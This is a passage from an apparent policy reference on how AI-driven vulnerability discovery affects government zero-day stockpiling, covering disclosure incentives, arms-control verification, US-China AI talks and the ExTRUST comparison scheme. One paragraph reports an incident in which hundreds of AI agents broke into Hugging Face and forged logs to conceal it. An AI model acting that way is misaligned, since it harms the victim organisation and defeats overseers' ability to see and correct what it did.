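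An agency can also search a program with its best private model, search again with every model its rival can use, and keep only the flaws that the rival's models miss. Attackers already do something similar with fuzzing. Chauvin notes that they concentrate on parts of a program that defenders are known not to fuzz, so that the two sides find different flaws. Even if the rival could find 90 percent of the agency's flaws, the agency could stockpile only the other 10 percent, and the low rediscovery rate would apply to those.

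The United States could do this more easily than China. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so an American agency can download them and run them in secret on any code it likes. A Chinese agency can't test the flaws it has found against an American model that the developer hasn't released. But neither side could rely on the results for long, because new models now arrive within months, and the next generation may easily find a flaw that every current model misses.

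Higher average overlap should therefore lead governments to disclose more ordinary flaws, while they continue to keep the unusual ones.

### New code and new flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe are optimistic about the long run only if defenders find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and do so faster than programmers introduce new ones. AI writes a growing share of new software, so it could introduce new flaws even as it helps defenders remove existing ones.

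Schneier calls much of this new code "instant software", meaning programs that AI writes for a particular person, organization or network. Outside attackers usually can't obtain such a program to study it, and they have little time to attack one that its owner deletes after a day. But a lot of instant software will stay on networks for years, and attackers can analyze anything that people upload to shared libraries.

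In a rough calculation, also this reference's own, the number of flaws left unpatched depends heavily on the share that defenders find. If programmers add *n* flaws each year and defenders find and patch a share *d* of all the flaws present, the number left at the end of each year settles at *n*(1 − *d*)/*d*. With 1,000 new flaws a year, defenders who find 95 percent are left with about 53, while those who find 50 percent are left with 1,000. If AI doubled the number of new flaws, both figures would double, but the defenders who find 95 percent would still have only about 105.

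On these numbers, the quality of defenders' searches matters more than how much code AI writes. The best time to search is before release, because nobody has installed the program yet and so a repair exposes no one. Chauvin expects new code searched this way to ship largely free of vulnerabilities, and Green describes companies already rebuilding their tools to do such searches. But a hospital employee who asks an AI system to write a scheduling program may not also ask it to check for flaws.

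New flaws will therefore probably replace the fixed ones unevenly. The core of an operating system changes slowly and has expert maintainers, so its flaws could become rare even while the total number in the world's software grows. States that depend on flaws in widely used systems would then have to look for them in less carefully written software on the same networks.

### If governments run short of exploits

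Buchanan and Sulmeyer hoped for a future in which new code is secure and defenders have patched most old flaws, though they didn't predict it. Buchanan thought a model like Mythos would clearly help attackers if anyone could use it now, and that giving it to defenders first was meant to reduce that advantage. He advises Anthropic, which runs such a program, but Sulmeyer also called giving defenders early access the best available way to give them a fighting chance, though he was skeptical that society would manage the transition.

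A scarcity of exploits would not end intrusion, because a spy can enter a network with a stolen password even if the program that accepts it has no flaw. Chauvin expects AI-run intrusions into live networks to remain a problem long after exploits become scarce. Intrusions used to require skilled people working step by step, which protected many minor targets that weren't worth an attacker's time. Scarcity would therefore weaken the reasons to stockpile flaws much more than the reasons to enter a rival's networks.

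Governments might also try to replace the flaws they lose. Green bases this worry on the history of encrypted phones. In 2014, the FBI began a campaign called Going Dark to warn that encryption was putting evidence out of its reach. Two years later, the FBI tried to force Apple to unlock a terrorist's iPhone. The dispute ended when an outside company said it could hack the phone without Apple's help. For the next decade, police and intelligence agencies kept asking companies to build ways into encrypted devices, but with less urgency, because they could buy hacking tools instead.

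If those tools stop working, Green expects strong demand to return for backdoors, which are deliberate ways around a system's security. TechCrunch's *How AI could make it harder for governments to use hacking tools* reports the same concern. Green's forecast about exploits may be too optimistic, but governments could begin demanding backdoors as soon as the tools became unreliable, well before every flaw was fixed.

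A backdoor would be a poor substitute for a secret flaw in a rival's systems. Green points out that a backdoor would mostly weaken the country that ordered it, and that foreign governments could look for ways to use it. AI would help them look. He thinks some governments might stop using American software altogether, which would give them less reason to want its flaws fixed.

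## Ways to ease the dilemma

AI may eventually make flaws scarce in well-maintained software, but states can reduce their fear of each other before then. Some remedies make intrusion less useful, and others make it less frightening or help a state see more of what its rival is doing. Any remedy that relies on a rival's promise also needs a way to check that the rival is keeping it.

Buchanan's proposals are modest. In the reviews collected by Nye and colleagues, Slayton notes that Buchanan calls himself a "mitigator", someone who thinks states can reduce the risks of a security dilemma but not escape it. He recommends stronger basic defenses, more trust between the most capable states, and signals of restraint that require the sender to give something up.

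### Better defenses at home

Baseline defenses are ordinary precautions, such as installing patches, replacing unsupported systems and requiring a second proof of identity besides a password. In a review for the Modern War Institute (2017), Hilary Hurd describes one of Buchanan's examples, an intrusion that became public in 2015, in which hackers took confidential data on nine to fourteen million American government employees from the Office of Personnel Management. The hackers succeeded largely because the office used old systems and didn't require a second proof of identity. According to Slayton, Buchanan observes that most successful intrusions use known flaws that the owners could have patched.

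Baseline defenses threaten nobody, and they work whether or not a rival believes in or copies them. They also keep out many of the criminals and amateurs whose intrusions a frightened government might blame on a rival, as American officials did in 1998 when they blamed Iraq for intrusions by teenagers.

Slayton points out that this advice is hard to reconcile with the belief that attackers always have the advantage in cyberspace, since investment in defense would then be bound to fail. The advice makes more sense under her own view, that the balance between offense and defense depends on how well each side manages its systems.

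But baseline defenses could make stockpiling more attractive. If easy methods stop working, an intelligence service determined to break into a particular ministry will need a zero-day, so zero-days become more valuable to the states that can find them. Better defenses would still prevent a great deal of harm, and they matter more now that AI can cheaply turn published patches into exploits.

### Signals that cost something

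Any government can say that it means no harm, so its rival learns little from hearing it. A signal is convincing only if a state with hostile plans would lose more than it gained by sending it. Suppose a reputation for restraint is worth 5 to any state. A state that wants only safety loses 3 by disclosing its best exploits, and a state planning an attack loses 8. Only the peaceful state gains by disclosing, so a rival can trust the disclosure as a sign of peaceful intent.

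Disclosure stops working as a signal if the hostile state can disclose second-rate exploits instead, which lowers its payoff by 1, and its rival can't tell the difference. Both kinds of state then benefit from disclosing, so the rival can't use disclosure to tell them apart. AI makes this failure more likely, because a state that can find a replacement within a week loses little by giving up even a good exploit.

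Disclosing a flaw in shared software has another weakness as a signal: it also protects the discloser's own hospitals, so the rival can attribute it to self-interest. A disclosure would be more convincing if only the rival used the software. If an American agency found a flaw in code that Chinese programmers had added to their own version of Linux, and told them about it, no American computer would be safer. The agency would be admitting that it had searched Chinese code, but Beijing presumably assumes that already.

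Buchanan's other costly signal is support for strong encryption, which makes a state's own spying harder everywhere and for a long time. Foreign experts can also check the mathematics. But governments have abused trust in the encryption they recommend. In 2006 the American standards agency, NIST, approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Researchers soon showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a secret way to predict its output. Documents leaked by Snowden strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Even when Washington's recommendations are sincere, foreign governments therefore have good reason to trust only encryption that their own experts have examined.

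Hurd raises a practical objection to restraint. Governments often identify attackers by breaking into their networks, and she doubts that the United States could otherwise have known that North Korea had hacked the film company Sony. A state that stopped intruding would find it harder to blame the right country. She also thought in 2017 that Washington was unlikely to restrain itself, because senior officials had just described the world as an arena in which nations compete for advantage.

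A simpler remedy is for leaders to understand the dilemma. Lindsay suggests in his review that awareness of it "may help to disarm it", and Buchanan replies that this was why he wrote the book. An official who knows that spies and saboteurs leave the same traces may ask for more evidence before retaliating. Such awareness helps only where fear is the problem, not where states intrude because they see an opportunity.

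### Why inspectors can't count exploits

Nuclear arms control relied on counting weapons. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Satellites could watch for missile silos and submarines, which are large and take years to build.

Kello notes that code has almost no mass, which makes this sort of verification very hard. An exploit fits on a memory stick, and a state that deletes one copy in front of an inspector may have others. An inspector who examined an exploit closely enough to confirm what it did would also learn how to use it or block it. Kello adds that the number and skill of hackers outside government make verification even harder. A state could, for example, leave its exploits with a contractor.

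AI makes even an accurate count of stockpiled vulnerabilities less useful, because a government could destroy its whole stockpile and use a model to build another within weeks. Inspectors might try to count AI chips instead, since making and running them requires factories and large data centers, but defenders also use these chips to find flaws to repair.

States can verify a promise about targets more easily than one about stockpiles. If the United States and China agreed to stay out of each other's power grids, each could look for intruders at home without asking to see the other's exploits. Enforcing the agreement would depend on how often they found them. In the repeated stockpiling game, cooperation was very hard when each violation had only a 5 percent chance of being detected. With a 50 percent chance, the states would need to value the next round only about two-thirds as much as the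 current one. AI tools that detect intruders well could therefore make such a promise much easier to enforce. For now, finding no intruders is weak evidence that the other side has complied, because Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for at least five years. A state that did find an intruder would also have to show which government had sent it.

### UN norms and the Pall Mall Process

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that states should encourage the responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. The General Assembly then called on all UN members to be guided by the group's report.

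This norm addresses the right problem but requires very little. A government can encourage researchers to report flaws while its own intelligence agency keeps the ones it finds. The United States accepted the norm in 2015, when the NSA was still using EternalBlue. China could argue that its 48-hour rule also encourages reporting, even though the reports go to the state. Since the norm doesn't specify what an agency must do with a flaw, nobody can show an agency has broken it.

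A later UN working group, open to all members, finished in July 2025 by agreeing to set up a permanent forum for discussing these issues. It at least gives states time to develop a shared idea of which intrusions are normal. But the forum works by consensus, so any state that benefits from the ambiguity can help preserve it. Reinhold and colleagues find that international efforts so far have focused on transparency and confidence-building, and have done nothing to limit stockpiles.

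Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with companies that sell hacking tools. In April 2025, about two dozen governments backed its voluntary code of practice. Under the code, governments should control exports of these tools, buy only from responsible sellers, and oversee how their agencies use what they buy.

The process addresses a cause of the problem, since these companies supply governments that have few hackers of their own. Export licenses and contracts also leave records, unlike a secret stockpile. But China and Russia, which both have their own hackers, had not joined when the governments agreed on the code. The code also doesn't restrict governments that find flaws themselves, so it would do little about rivalry between major powers. As open-weight models improve, small governments may not need these companies either.

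### The 2015 promise on commercial espionage

In the best-known agreement between rivals about hacking, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in September 2015 that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its own companies an advantage. The agreement did not restrict ordinary espionage, which probably made it possible, since neither side would have given that up.

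The early evidence was encouraging, but it does not establish that the agreement reduced intrusions. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In 2015 it was threatening sanctions, and Xi was reorganizing the armed forces. Any of these could have reduced the intrusions, and some hackers may have become harder to detect.

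The improvement didn't last. In late 2018 the NSA's Rob Joyce said that China was no longer keeping the agreement. That December, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing commercial secrets in a long campaign linked to the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation.

Even so, the agreement had advantages that a ban on stockpiling would lack. It covered one kind of conduct, private companies could look for violations in their customers' networks, and the threat of sanctions gave Beijing a reason to comply. The agreement is reasonable evidence that pressure and a narrow promise can change a rival's behavior for a year or two. It is much weaker evidence that governments can calm each other's fears, because theft for profit doesn't come from fear, and the agreement allowed intrusions motivated by fear.

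### Hotlines and the US-China talks on AI

A hotline lets a government ask about an intrusion before it assumes the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first one in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 2013, Washington and Moscow agreed to also use their nuclear communication centers for serious cyber incidents, and added a telephone line between senior officials. The Obama administration used the nuclear channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. American officials saw no attack on the voting itself, but nobody outside the Russian government can say whether the warning prevented one.

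A hotline is useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that attacked on purpose could also use the line to claim the attack was an accident. A call is more convincing if the caller provides something the other side can check, such as the addresses the intruder is using or instructions for removing its code.

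AI creates a new use for such a line. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, argues that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled incident for deliberate escalation. The AI break-in of July 2026 shows how this could happen. Chen (2026) reports in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the American company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing would have found an American system concealing its actions. OpenAI's records would have been the best evidence that nobody had ordered the break-in.

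The US and China had already tried talking about AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were badly matched because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

Before the talks resumed in 2026, Chen's sources said that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. These steps could help against criminals who use the laboratories' models, but they would do little about intelligence agencies, which can run open-weight models where no laboratory can see them.

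The first dialogue took place that September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington soon afterwards. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, which announced further talks by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

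A week later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Whether the channel would work in a crisis depends on these details. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

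The channel could still be useful for accidents, because neither government wants to be blamed for a model that has escaped its developer's control. It is much less suited to deliberate intrusions, since an American official could hardly use it to explain what the NSA was doing in a Chinese network.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. Quiet pre-positioning in a port's network may not count as a major operation, and a victim could not tell from the code whether a person had approved it. In the same interview, Bessent called a continued American lead the best defense against "dangerous"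 Chinese models, but Beijing has the same reason to want a lead of its own.

### Comparing stockpiles in secret

Inspection fails partly because a state can't show anyone its exploits without losing them. Reinhold and colleagues designed ExTRUST so that states could find out which flaws they have in common without showing each other their lists. It relies on multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography that lets several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own data secret. The procedure has five steps:

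1. Each state describes every flaw it submits in a standard form, giving the type of mistake, the product and version, and the name of the faulty function (a named section of the program).
2. It converts each description into a 256-bit fingerprint. Identical descriptions always produce the same fingerprint.
3. It adds random dummy entries until its list is as long as everyone else's, which hides how many flaws it has.
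4. It attaches two secret random numbers to each entry. One will mean "match" and the other "no match".
5. The states' computers jointly compare the lists and publish one of the two numbers for each entry. Everyone can see the number, but only the state that made the entry knows what it means.

Reinhold and colleagues would make the lists as long as the largest stockpile. If only two states took part, the one with the smaller stockpile would learn exactly how many vulnerabilities its rival had, so they would do better to agree on a generous length beforehand. For example, States A and B could each submit ten entries, most of them dummies.

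| Flaw | State A | State B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped password check in Courier | Submits it | Submits it with the same description | Both learn that the other has it |
| Memory error in a mail server | Submits it, naming one function | Submits it, naming another | No match, although both have it |
| Flaw in a router | Submits it | Does not have it | A sees no match |
| Flaw in a database | Has it, but leaves it out | Submits it | B wrongly thinks A may not have it |

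Both states now have good reasons to disclose the Courier flaw, though nothing forces them to. Each knows that the other can use it, so keeping it gives neither an advantage, and a patch would protect both. Each can also search its own ministries for signs that the other has already used it. That intelligence gives suspicious governments a selfish reason to take part. The danger is that one state will use the exploit at once, before the other has patched the flaw.

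Reinhold and colleagues estimate that ExTRUST would take about seven minutes to compare two states' lists of up to 1,000 flaws each. With 15 states, it would take a little over eight hours, which is fast enough for a weekly check. They rejected a simpler method using secure areas inside commercial processors, because every state would have to trust the country that made the chips. No government is known to have used ExTRUST.

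As the mail server example shows, a match can be missed when two experts describe the same flaw differently. They can disagree about which function is at fault, and a more detailed form makes disagreement more likely. Reinhold and colleagues accept missed matches because a false match would be worse, since it could persuade a state to give up a flaw that nobody else had. They leave open whether experts working separately would write matching descriptions at all. Each state could perhaps run the same open-weight AI model on its own computers to write the descriptions, though even one model may describe a flaw differently when it starts from a different exploit.

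Withheld entries, like A's database flaw, are harder to deal with. ExTRUST can't detect them, so B can never be sure that it alone knows about an unmatched flaw. But withholding a flaw also hurts the state that does it. A, for example, will not learn that B can use the same flaw to enter A's own databases. A government might therefore submit most of its stockpile and leave out only the exploits it was using or saving for a war, which are the ones its rival fears most.

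An honest comparison could even do harm. In Moore and colleagues' game, it would help two equally skilled states that both stockpile, because they would disclose the flaws they shared. But when the harm to their publics is 0.5, one of the states already discloses everything it finds, so a flaw stays open only if the other state alone finds it, which happens a quarter of the time. With ExTRUST, either state would keep a flaw it knew only it held, so flaws would stay open half the time. For these more dangerous flaws, uncertainty about the rival does more good than the comparison would.

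### Fishing with guesses

A state could also submit flaws it doesn't have. Reinhold and colleagues first tried storing all the fingerprints on a shared ledger, but found that any member could secretly write millions of plausible descriptions, convert them to fingerprints and look for matches on its own copy of the ledger. Joint computation prevents this because a state can test a guess only by entering it in the comparison.

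ExTRUST doesn't require a state to prove that it holds the flaws it submits, so a state could submit guesses. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and each could contain 20 types of mistake. That makes 200,000 possible descriptions, and a state with room for 1,000 entries could test only half a percent of them. An AI model that had read the code could do far better than random guessing by ranking the descriptions by likelihood. If the real flaw usually ranked in the top 1,000, the state's entries would usually be enough to find a match. The state would learn from a match which function to examine, and a good model could probably then find the flaw and build the exploit.

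The rival would see the match too, conclude that its secret was out, and perhaps disclose the flaw. Reinhold and colleagues recognized in their first design that a state could bluff to make a rival give up an exploit. The public would benefit, since a real flaw would get fixed, but a government that lost several exploits to bluffs would stop taking part.

A better defense would be to require proof. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. In 2021, researchers funded by DARPA used them to prove that they had working exploits for small programs without revealing the exploits. If this became practical for large programs, states could reject every entry that came without a proof. That would stop the guessing, though states could still withhold their best exploits.

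### A market in permission to keep flaws

In *Quo Vadis Cyber Arms Control?* (2019), the German security researcher Matthias Schulze sketched an international version of the equities process and a trading scheme for zero-days. He modeled the scheme on emissions trading, in which governments limit total pollution and companies buy and sell permits to emit a share of it.

If the idea were applied to zero-days, two states might each receive 50 permits. A state that held 60 flaws would have to disclose ten or buy ten more permits. It would give up the flaws it valued least, so the total would fall with the smallest loss to both states. Each state could also keep the few exploits it considered essential, which would make a limit easier to accept than a ban.

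A tax on stockpiled flaws would be harder to enforce than a tax on pollution, because regulators can measure a factory's emissions but not a secret stockpile. A state with 60 flaws could declare 50 and avoid paying for the other ten. Rewarding states for disclosing flaws would work better, because the software maker can confirm that a reported flaw is real. States with good AI models would then earn most of the rewards by reporting many easily found flaws while keeping their best ones, but the reported flaws would at least be repaired.
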